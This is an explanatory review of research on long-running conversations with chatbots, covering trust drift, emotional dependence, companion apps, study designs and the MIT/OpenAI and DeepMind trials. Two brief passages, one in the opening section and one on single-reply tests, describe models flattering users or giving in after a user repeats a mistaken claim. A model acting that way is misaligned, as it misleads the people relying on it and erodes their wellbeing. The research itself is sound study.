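# What Happens to People and Chatbots over Extended Conversation: Research Findings and Their Use in Governance

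## What extended conversation with a chatbot is and how researchers came to study it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Extended conversation with a chatbot means either one very long session or many sessions over days, weeks or months. In that time, a person's trust, habits and feelings can change, and so can the chatbot's answers. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, measure these changes and look for their causes, as do psychologists and, more recently, some of the people who build language models.

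*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical users who each mention feeling low ten times. The first does so within a single conversation, perhaps only out of curiosity or a wish to talk the subject through. The second raises it once a week for ten weeks, which may point to something more serious. The amount of text is about the same, and both users quite possibly get the same replies, such as a kind sentence or a suggestion to get some sleep or ring a friend. A reviewer who checked any one of these replies would find nothing wrong with it. A clinician might well object that ten mentions in one evening can be an emergency, but the difference between the two users is still how the mentions are spread over time, which no single reply shows. An effect that arises from the exchange over time and can't be seen in one reply is an interaction-level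 phenomenon.

### Turns, sessions and months

A turn, the smallest unit of a conversation, is one message from the user and the model's reply. A session is one uninterrupted period of conversation. A relationship runs over weeks or months and includes the time between sessions. Different problems appear at each scale. A wrong dose of medicine is visible in a single turn, but it takes a session to see a model give in after the user repeats the same mistaken claim six times. Over months, a user may gradually stop phoning her sister, and this happens mostly when she isn't using the chatbot.

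Extended conversation can mean eight hours in one night or five minutes a day for a year, and findings about one do not automatically apply to the other. The term "long-term" is even less precise. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, a study of older adults talking with a robot, notes that research on human-robot interaction has no agreed standard for it. One proposed minimum is five sessions, and another is three sessions on three consecutive days. Claims about long-term effects are therefore hard to interpret without the number of sessions and the number of weeks.

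People often don't distinguish in everyday speech between several things that can change in that time. Trust is the user's belief that the chatbot will serve them well when they cannot fully check it, as when a tenant believes the chatbot is right about how much notice she must give. Reliance is acting on its output, as when she sends her landlord the letter it drafted. Over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong, as when that letter gives the wrong notice period. A user can easily trust a chatbot without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. The tenant may trust the chatbot and still call a lawyer because a large deposit is at stake, or distrust it and send the letter anyway because the deadline is midnight.

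Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for emotional support. A widower who talks to one every night and cannot settle when the service is down shows a sign of it. Adaptation means that a user behaves differently towards a chatbot, or a model answers a user differently, because of earlier exchanges. For example, a user who began by writing polite paragraphs may now type three words, and the model may leave meat out of the recipes it gives her because she once mentioned that she is a vegetarian.

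### What the model has before it when it answers

At every turn of a conversation, a chatbot product assembles one long text, called the context, from the operator's instructions, any stored notes about the user, the earlier messages and replies, and finally the new message. The language model has no memory between turns, so it processes the whole context each time to produce its reply. By the fortieth turn, the context includes thirty-nine of the model's own replies, so a concession or a warm tone early in the conversation can still affect its answers hours later. The context also has a maximum length, and when a conversation exceeds it, the product has to drop or summarise the oldest part.

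A new session starts with none of this unless the product has a memory feature. Such a feature typically saves short notes about the user (two children, nursing exam in June) or retrieves passages from old conversations, and inserts them into the new context. The model itself can stay the same while its context changes. Even so, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a person at interaction 500 is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, partly because of their own earlier behaviour. This complicates measurement, because if someone's trust rises over six months, the person may have changed, or the chatbot, or both.

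A context also doesn't show when messages were sent unless the product adds dates. Without them, ten mentions of low mood look much the same whether they were made over an evening or a season. Adding dates may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models of that period often failed to work out how much time had passed, even when the exact times were available.

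### From ELIZA to an exercise coach called Laura

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum, in *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot*, calls it the first chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program scanned a sentence for a keyword, split the sentence up using a template and combined some of the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it took whatever stood between "you" and "me" and returned "What makes you think I hate you". It worked best when imitating a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum argued that users themselves supplied the background knowledge and insight they credited to the program.

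People wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, and therapists suggested automated therapy. Both reactions shocked Weizenbaum, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a short summary of his 1976 book. These accounts are anecdotes, and his 1966 paper describes the program but contains no experiment on its users, let alone on users who came back.

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran a long series of experiments, published together in 1996, which showed that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. Fabes and colleagues report that participants answered a polite computer politely, brought gendered expectations to a machine with gender cues, and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. A social response to a chatbot is therefore fairly ordinary and not in itself a sign of loneliness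 or confusion. The experiments could not show whether the response lasts, because they typically put a person in front of a simple machine only once.

The modern account of trust in automation came from research on cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, treats trust as an attitude in which a person expects a system to further their aims, although they cannot be sure it will and could lose something if it fails. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. Safety depends on calibration, or how closely trust matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators showed the opposite problem, disuse, when they distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped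 them.

Lee and See also describe a loop. Someone who distrusts a system avoids using it, sees little of what it can do and so has little reason to trust it more. Someone who trusts it uses it, watches it less closely and may come to trust it even more, though it occasionally fails. A small difference in first impressions can therefore lead one person to rely on a system and another to avoid it. Applied to chatbots, the loop implies that trust could rise for months without any improvement in the chatbot, which researchers would call trust drift.

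The theory only partly applies to chatbots, however. Fabes and colleagues point out that trust research developed around bounded tasks with outputs that are fairly easy to measure, while a chatbot will talk about anything. An instrument shows whether an autopilot is holding its altitude, but a user who asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother has no comparable way to check the answer, so he may never get the correction that a ship's crew eventually gets.

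In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard observed that every earlier study of conversational characters had used a single session. They used Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, to show how short tests can miss problems that emerge with repeated use. Many users came to loathe Clippit over time, but Bickmore and Picard inferred that it must have done well in short tests because Microsoft would not otherwise have released it.

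Their own experiment asked 101 people to take up exercise over a month. One group spent about ten minutes a day with Laura, an animated coach who made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations. A second group used a strictly businesslike version of Laura, and a third did not use Laura at all. Users chose what to say from menus. A database stored what they told her, an early form of memory that let her bring up details on later days, such as that a user liked to exercise with a friend.

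Users rated how much they liked and trusted Laura on a seven-point scale. The sociable Laura scored 4.51 after a week, against 4.30 for the businesslike one, and 4.64 against 4.33 near the end of the month. At the last session, 69% of her users chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", compared with 35% in the businesslike group. The gap in the ratings is small, and Bickmore and Picard tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, which is a lenient test. The sociable Laura also did not get people to exercise more than the businesslike one did. But the bond had not faded by day 27, which was a new finding. Most of the participants they interviewed said the conversations had become repetitive at some point, and a few said this had hurt their motivation.

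### Replika, Mitsuku and the novelty effect

Companion chatbots, which people use to sustain a social or emotional relationship, let researchers study relationships that users had started for themselves. Replika is one of the most popular. For *My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad et al., 2021), Marita Skjuve and her colleagues in Norway asked 18 people who already regarded their Replika as a friend how the friendship had developed. The users said it began superficially, out of curiosity. They then came to trust the chatbot more and told it more personal things, before reaching a stable period in which they might talk to it less often but still valued it.

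The team next followed 25 new users for 12 weeks. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) reported that the relationships formed gradually and mostly as predicted by social penetration theory, a theory of human friendship in which closeness grows as people reveal more about themselves. It also found that the relationships varied widely from person to person and that technical trouble could end one altogether. A third paper, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), used regular questionnaires from 28 users. It found that the range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured, and that the depth of conversation developed in at least four different ways. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), states that the samples of the second and third papers overlap,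 so the three papers draw on fewer than 71 people in total and are not three independent confirmations.

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis at Tilburg University in the Netherlands got a very different result. They had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, seven times over three weeks and fill in a questionnaire after each conversation. Ratings of intimacy, empathy, attraction and conversation quality fell over the sessions, and feelings of friendship stayed low. In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), the researchers explained that the participants, mostly students, were charmed at first but then noticed that Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave answers that made no sense.

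Such a decline after a positive start is typical of the novelty effect. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* describes how people with little experience of robots respond to them differently, and often more positively, simply because the encounter is new. A rating from a first session may therefore reflect the newness more than the chatbot. It is unclear how long the effect lasts. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* could not rule out that its participants were still in what the field calls the honeymoon period after ten sessions in five weeks.

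Novelty cannot fully explain why the Tilburg and Norwegian results differed, because the Replika users had a first week too. Replika may have been the better companion, but the participants also differed. Skjuve's participants had chosen a companion chatbot for themselves, and her first study included only people who had made friends with it, which excluded anyone who gave up after three days. The Tilburg participants talked to Mitsuku every other day because researchers had asked them to. There could therefore be a large selection effect, a difference that comes from who chooses to use a system rather than from using it.

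The studies also used different methods. An average across 118 people can fall even as a few of them grow attached, and interviews bring out those few. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024) notes the same contradiction across the literature, between laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals in their own surroundings. Both sets of findings can be right, because Croes and Antheunis measured what happens to people assigned to a rather limited chatbot, while Skjuve's group traced how attachment grows in people who sought one out. Neither study can show what share of all users become attached, which is the figure a regulator would probably want.

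All of these people were talking to chatbots that predated ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. In a more recent experiment, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), average closeness to the chatbot rose from 2.60 after the first session to 2.89 after the second. This is the opposite of the Mitsuku pattern, though two sessions are very few. Over a longer interval, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice. Those who used social chatbots more intensively at the start reported more companionship use and more self-disclosure later. Heavy use may have led to these behaviors, or people already inclined toward them may have used the chatbots heavily from the beginning.

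### Why tests of single replies fell short

Developers usually test a model by scoring its reply to a prompt or by scoring one short dialogue. This works well for many dangers. One reply can show, for example, whether a model will explain how to make a poison. Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety work has concentrated on risks visible at a single moment and has neglected those that build up. Training has the same bias, because developers commonly tune models towards the replies that people prefer on the spot. People can prefer a flattering reply every time they compare it with another, even if hearing such replies daily for a year would be bad for them.

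Longer tests solve only part of this problem. A script can put a model through two hundred turns in a few minutes, which may well show how its answers shift as the context fills up. But it can't show changes in a person's sleep or friendships, because no person takes part and little time passes. Most conversation datasets are also limited, since they consist of single sessions in which the user wants one thing. Over several months, people change jobs or fall ill and want something different from the same chatbot. The companies that run the chatbots own most records of use over such long periods, so outside researchers have had to recruit volunteers, ask users to donate their chats, or simulate users with another model.

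## Choosing a study design that can show change over time

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether talking to a chatbot every day makes people lonelier. Researchers would have to measure the same people at least twice to find out whether their loneliness changed. To find out whether the chatbot affected their loneliness, researchers would also need to estimate how lonely those people would have been without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. Study designs differ mostly in how researchers make that estimate, and several designs don't include one.

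### Five ways to collect evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to a chatbot or none. Large groups start out similar in age, loneliness, free time and traits nobody measured, so a difference between them at the end comes from the chatbot or from chance. Mitchell and colleagues, who compare the main designs, point out that researchers can also fix the topics and adjust the model, as in a four-week trial that exposed people to models built to seek a relationship with them. But participants have to keep to a schedule, they know that someone is logging their chats, and many quit. The label "randomised trial" also isn't always reliable. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to Skjuve's 2023 study of self-disclosure to Replika, which had no comparison group.

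Conversation logs show what people do when no researcher has asked anything of them. A company can search millions of chats and follow users for months, at a scale no trial could match, but it usually knows little about their lives outside the chats. It can't tell whether a man who talks to the chatbot more in March has come to depend on it or has just lost his job. Averages across users can also shift because new users have joined, even if nobody's behavior has changed.

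Outside researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories and answer a survey. This links the conversations to some facts about the person, but only for people who agree. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited 442 ChatGPT users to share records of how much they used it, and 326 did. These people had already spent weeks in a paid study, and the records held only information such as message counts and times. People would presumably refuse more often if asked for the full text of private conversations, particularly if they had confided something painful.

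Interviews and diaries can show how a change felt and in what order things happened. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users of companion chatbots. Many had turned to one when they were lonely or after a bereavement or breakup, and their emotional reliance could then deepen gradually. The pattern is worth investigating, but 18 people can't show how common it is, and someone who starts using a chatbot in grief may feel better or worse six months later for unrelated reasons. Interviews also depend on memory. A diary reduces that problem because the user writes at the time, though writing about a habit every evening may well change it.

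In studies with simulated users, a second language model plays the person. Researchers can then run conversations that might harm a real person, and repeat them thousands of times. Mitchell and colleagues note that most simulators cover only a few sessions and produce less realistic scenarios as the story lengthens. A simulator given a demographic profile may rely on stereotypes, and simulators can't reveal a kind of risk absent from their training data. Like a scripted test, a simulation provides evidence only about how the chatbot behaves.

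| Design | What it can establish about loneliness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether one version of a chatbot, or having one at all, changes loneliness during the study | What happens to people who choose a chatbot freely and keep it for years |
| Conversation logs | How often users mention loneliness, and whether that changes | How lonely they are when they aren't typing, and why |
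| Donated chats with a survey | Whether lonelier people talk to the chatbot differently | Whether the loneliness or the talking came first, and what the refusers are like |
| Diaries and interviews | How users themselves account for a change | How common the change is, and whether their account is right |
| Simulated users | How a model answers someone who sounds lonelier each session | The effect on any actual person |

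### The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial

A widely reported trial from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shows how much can depend on the analysis even when the design is good. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave people special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice with a rather distant, professional manner, or an engaging voice with a warmer one. They also randomly assigned each person one of three conversation types: a daily personal topic, such as a treasured memory; a daily practical topic, such as budgeting; or whatever the person wanted to talk about. The nine resulting groups averaged 109 people each. In all, 981 people finished the trial, exchanging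 more than 300,000 messages.

Participants in the trial filled in a questionnaire on each of four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. For socialising, they reported how many relatives and friends they were in touch with, could confide in or could call on for help. They answered the loneliness and socialising questionnaires at the start, but the other two only after a week, so the starting score for dependence includes any that formed in the first few days.

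In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper from OpenAI, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) summarised the March 2025 results. On average, people ended the month less lonely but also socialised less. Users of either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users who had spent the same amount of time on the chatbot. But people who used the neutral voice for long periods socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, and these differences faded with longer use.

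Most of this is missing from the abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. In it, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, meaning that any differences between groups could be due to chance. They also report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that a voice chatbot eases loneliness is relying on the older analysis.

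Fang and colleagues give no reason for the change in the abstract, but the March analysis has a fairly clear weakness. The advantages of voice appeared when the researchers held usage time constant, and the assigned mode may itself affect usage time. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Someone who spends twenty minutes a day typing to a plain text chatbot is probably keener, or lonelier, than someone who spends the same time with an engaging voice, so a comparison at equal usage time is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

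The lack of significant effects doesn't prove that the modes are equivalent. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for starting scores raises that chance. A large effect of voice is therefore unlikely, at least at the levels of use in this trial, where participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

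The study also cannot show whether the chatbot made anyone less lonely, because every group had one. Phang and colleagues list this among the limitations. Loneliness could have fallen because the weather improved, or because people tend to join a study when they feel low and then recover. This fault is easy to spot in a paper because the results describe a change from start to finish without comparing it to a group that had no chatbot.

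In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned some people to a companion chatbot and a comparison group to word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

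### Why heavy users may do worse anyway

The finding people repeat most readily from the MIT and OpenAI trial is that heavy use is linked to worse outcomes. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is observational, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily five minutes. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary of the research by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, therefore describes such links as correlations, not causes.

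Phang and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.217 between usage time and change in socialising, so people who used the chatbot more tended to end up with fewer friends and relatives to turn to. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 5%.

People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 between initial socialising and later usage. Fang and colleagues took starting scores into account, and heavier use still predicted less socialising at the end, so isolation on the first day can't easily explain the whole link. Changes in people's lives during the month could explain the rest. A participant whose flatmate moves out in week two may lose someone to confide in, gain some free evenings, and spend a few of them with the chatbot. The data would look the same if the chatbot had replaced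 the flatmate.

Changes in scores over time can also be misleading. Participants who socialised least at the start tended to improve slightly, even though they also used the chatbot more. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as a possible reason. Someone who answers a questionnaire in an unusually bad week will probably score better next time, whatever happens in between. A study that recruits only very lonely people and finds them less lonely a month later may have measured only regression to the mean.

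The remedy is to randomise use itself. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for fourteen days in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect with a margin of error running from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate. The benefit was no greater for people who had been using AI for more minutes a day, which weakens the case that harm depends on the amount of daily use. It was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

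This is much better evidence of cause than any comparison of heavy and light users, but it shows the effect of giving up a chatbot after a year, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting one. The participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected two weeks without AI to do them good. The study admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who felt they couldn't do without it.

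### OpenAI's study of emotional use

While the trial tested assigned conditions, Phang and colleagues studied ordinary use of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with the chatbot aloud. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as affection, requests for support or pet names. No one at the company read the chats. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. They also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups.

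Emotional use was very concentrated. Among roughly 6,000 power users who talked mainly in English, most triggered any given classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Rates rose steeply in the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Power users were already an extreme group, so a tenth of them is a far smaller share of all ChatGPT users. A safety test on a few hundred typical users could easily include none of these people, and they would barely affect an average over all users.

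Phang and colleagues also followed power users over three months. The share of conversations with emotional signs stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a minority. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the model or some event in the user's life caused the rise.

Comparing the logs with the trial revealed a selection effect that neither could have shown alone. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 logged conversations, most emotion classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more emotional signs than text users. The most likely explanation for the difference in the logs is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

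### Reading a state of mind from a scale or a text

Nobody can observe loneliness or dependence directly, so every study relies on a substitute. The most common is a questionnaire scale, a set of statements that people rate, with the ratings averaged into a score. Psychologists call a scale validated when earlier work has shown that it measures what it should in a particular population, but changing the wording can make that evidence no longer apply. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with a scale originally written to measure dependence on other people. Distress at losing a partner is a reasonable sign of emotional dependence, but a student who is distressed at losing a chatbot in exam week may only need it for revision.

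The choice of scale can also change a study's conclusion. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict how connected they felt later. PsyPost's headline, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, fits only the first result.

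People's reports of their own behaviour are not always reliable either. Two weeks after the blocking ended, participants in Zhao and colleagues' two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the others did. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The records covered fewer people and only ChatGPT, so they don't prove the self-reports wrong. Still, a paper that relies on self-reported hours should give some reason to believe them.

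Classifiers infer a user's state from the text instead of a questionnaire. In Phang and colleagues' system, a language model first judges whether a conversation touches on any of five broad themes, such as loneliness. It looks for narrower signs only if it finds a relevant theme, so if it misses the theme, it misses those signs too. In the trial, one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation, which inflates the count for long chats. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users could therefore look more emotional just because they talk for longer. Phang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a separate analysis that adjusts for it.

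More seriously, people's words are only loosely connected to their feelings. A person can be desperate and type nothing about it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn against treating silence as a sign of health. Some classifiers also measure the chatbot's behaviour, so if a company makes its model more affectionate, the number of affectionate replies will rise whether or not any user feels different. Phang and colleagues did find that, among about 400 users with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. That finding supports using classifiers to compare large groups, but it does not justify telling a particular user that they are dependent.

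### Faults that recur, and where they show

Readers can usually measure dropout by comparing how many people began a study with how many the researchers analysed. The MIT and OpenAI trial recruited 2,539 people, and 61% did not finish. If those who found the chatbot upsetting left first, the results would make it seem less upsetting than it was. Uneven dropout between groups is worse, because it undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the two-week group finished but only 74% of the one-day group did. Money may explain some of the gap, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71.

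Longer studies lose even more people. *Living with AI Companions*, the two-wave survey of Character.AI users, began with 1,182 people and reached 439 of them about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which adjusts the results using an estimate of how likely each person was to return. This correction helps only if the researchers have understood why people left. In the main analysis, they counted chatbot use as zero for the 108 returning participants who no longer used chatbots, and the results were consistent without those participants.

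Participants who know that researchers are watching may behave differently, and a paper's methods section will show how closely they were watched. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people answered questions after each day's required chat and again every week, for $100 in total. Most of them mainly aimed to chat for the minimum time. Someone completing a paid task poorly represents someone who opens a chatbot at night because they can't sleep.

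It is easy to see when a study is too short, but hard to fix. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too few for meaningful changes in well-being to appear. Zhao and colleagues found no difference in people's sense of competence or autonomy at the end of two weeks, but did find one two weeks after that. The later difference may be a delayed effect, or it may be chance, given how many outcomes they measured.

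A chatbot can change while a study is running. If a company makes its chatbot warmer in month three, users' answers in month six may reflect the update. A year-long survey such as *Living with AI Companions* is particularly vulnerable. A paper that names a brand and a range of dates but no model version may have this problem. New features cause a milder form of it. Advanced Voice Mode was fairly new when Phang and colleagues collected their data, and they suggest that people may still have been getting used to it.

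Testing many outcomes at once raises the chance of false alarms. The MIT and OpenAI trial can compare each voice mode with text, and each set topic with open conversation, on four outcomes, which makes sixteen comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. The standard protection is to register the main questions before collecting data and apply a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Registration also lets readers see how the analysis differed from the plan. Zhao and colleagues had planned a simpler comparison of scores at the start and end, then used a model that included every survey. They disclosed the change and reported that the simpler method gave similar results.

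News coverage often leaves out these details. Stanford University's AI institute announced a study of Character.AI users under the title *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), the researchers analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users, and people with small social networks who sought virtual friends had poor well-being. Both headlines suggest that companions may increase loneliness, but the finding PhillyVoice describes would look the same if unhappy people with few friends were more likely to seek out a companion.

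### A checklist for claims that chatbot use causes an effect

1. What did the researchers assign by lot? Only a difference between those groups is strong evidence of cause.
2. What was the comparison: no chatbot, another activity or a different chatbot?
3. How many people started, how many finished, and did one group lose more than the other?
4. How many minutes a day did people use the chatbot, and for how many weeks?
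5. Did they choose the chatbot themselves, and what else might explain both that choice and the outcome?
6. Has anyone validated the scale or classifier for chatbot users, and does a second measure agree?
7. How many outcomes did the researchers test, and which did they name in advance?
8. Which model version did people use, and did it change during the study?
9. How large is the effect in standard deviations, and how wide is the margin of error?

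## Measuring how trust changes across sessions

People who trust a chatbot more after a month than on the first day may have grown careless, or they may have learned that it is reliable. A bookkeeper who checks all of a new colleague's figures in January can reasonably check only a few by June if the colleague rarely makes mistakes. Rising trust is a problem only when it exceeds what the system's reliability justifies. Researchers therefore need to measure both trust and reliability, but with chatbots they have mostly measured trust alone.

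*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes studies that ask people how much they trust an AI system from studies that observe whether people follow its advice. The paper defines overtrust as accepting incorrect recommendations and undertrust as rejecting correct ones.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

In an invented example, an office worker gets 100 suggestions a week from a chatbot. In both week one and week four, 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

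| | Week one | Week four |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions she accepts, out of 80 | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong suggestions she accepts, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| All the suggestions she accepts, out of 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 45 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The chatbot is no more reliable in week four, so if her acceptance reflects her trust, the rise from 76 to 92 is trust drift. She uses more of the good advice than before, but she is much worse at telling it from bad advice.

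But she still makes the same number of mistakes. In week one she rejected 12 right suggestions and accepted 8 wrong ones, and in week four she rejected 4 right ones and accepted 16 wrong ones, for a total of 20 each time. Whether week four is worse depends on what the suggestions are about. If they are about the wording of emails, she may have saved herself a lot of checking with little harm. If they are about doses of medicine, she now accepts twice as many wrong doses.

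A user's acceptance rate can match a chatbot's reliability even if the user doesn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right in 80 of 100 suggestions, and a user accepts 80 of the 100 at random. On average, the user would accept 64 of the 80 right suggestions and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. That is 80% of each, so the gap between the two acceptance rates would be zero.

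To calculate the gap, researchers have to know which suggestions were right. They can usually determine this in a quiz, but rarely with personal advice. The best evidence on calibration therefore comes from rather artificial tasks, and studies of personal conversations provide very little.

### Five days of relationship advice

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial of how people's view of a chatbot changes from day to day. In the trial, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or ways of showing affection. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout did not differ clearly between the groups.

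The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The unpersonalised version kept nothing from earlier sessions. The memory version received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations, similar to what a commercial memory feature might provide. The profile version received a description of the person that another language model wrote from their answers to a long questionnaire about their life, values and hobbies.

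After each session, participants rated the chatbot. For closeness, they chose one of seven pictures showing themselves and the chatbot. (Closeness is only one sign of attachment, which has measures of its own.)

| Daily rating | Change per session, in points | d per session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Competence | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Depth or intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | 0.12 |
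| "I would act on the advice" | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness of the chatbot's behaviour | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Because of how Akbulut and colleagues set up their statistical model, these figures strictly apply only to the unpersonalised group. The other groups changed in nearly the same way, and neither kind of personalisation made closeness, competence or usefulness rise significantly faster.

Closeness rose by about 0.6 points on its seven-point scale over the four steps from the first day to the fifth. That is a d of roughly 0.3 when measured, as usual, against how much people differ from one another. Multiplying the paper's d for one step by four gives a larger figure, 0.76, because Akbulut and colleagues divided by the variation left over after removing lasting differences between people.

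The unpersonalised group is a fairly good test of whether trust can rise without any change in the chatbot. Its chatbot started afresh each day, so it knew no more about the user on day five than on day one, yet people's ratings of its competence rose. Their ratings of its appropriateness stayed flat, so they weren't simply rating everything higher.

This still doesn't prove trust drift, because nobody measured how good the advice was. The first day's ratings may have been too low and the later ones better calibrated. The topics also changed from day to day, and some may have suited the chatbot better. Participants may also have learned to ask better questions, which would have made the advice more useful even though the model was the same.

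Willingness to act on the advice followed a slightly different pattern. After the first session it was lower in both personalised groups than in the unpersonalised group, by 0.35 standard deviations with the memory version and 0.41 with the profile version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session. Both versions had the same instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may account for the difference. Willingness then rose faster in the profile group than in the unpersonalised group, closing about half of the gap by day five. These results cover only what people said they would do, since nobody checked whether they acted on the advice.

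### Paperclips, disclosures and human advisers

To test reliance directly, Akbulut and colleagues ended the trial with a task unrelated to relationships, in which participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised 10 cents for each use that was physically possible and another $2 if every use was. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were possible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions each person accepted.

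Personalisation had no clear effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. Compared with the unpersonalised group, the memory group accepted 0.12 more on average and the profile group 0.17 more, and both differences could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance, the memory group accepted 0.48 more of the sound suggestions (d = 0.17, p = 0.027, not corrected for the number of tests).

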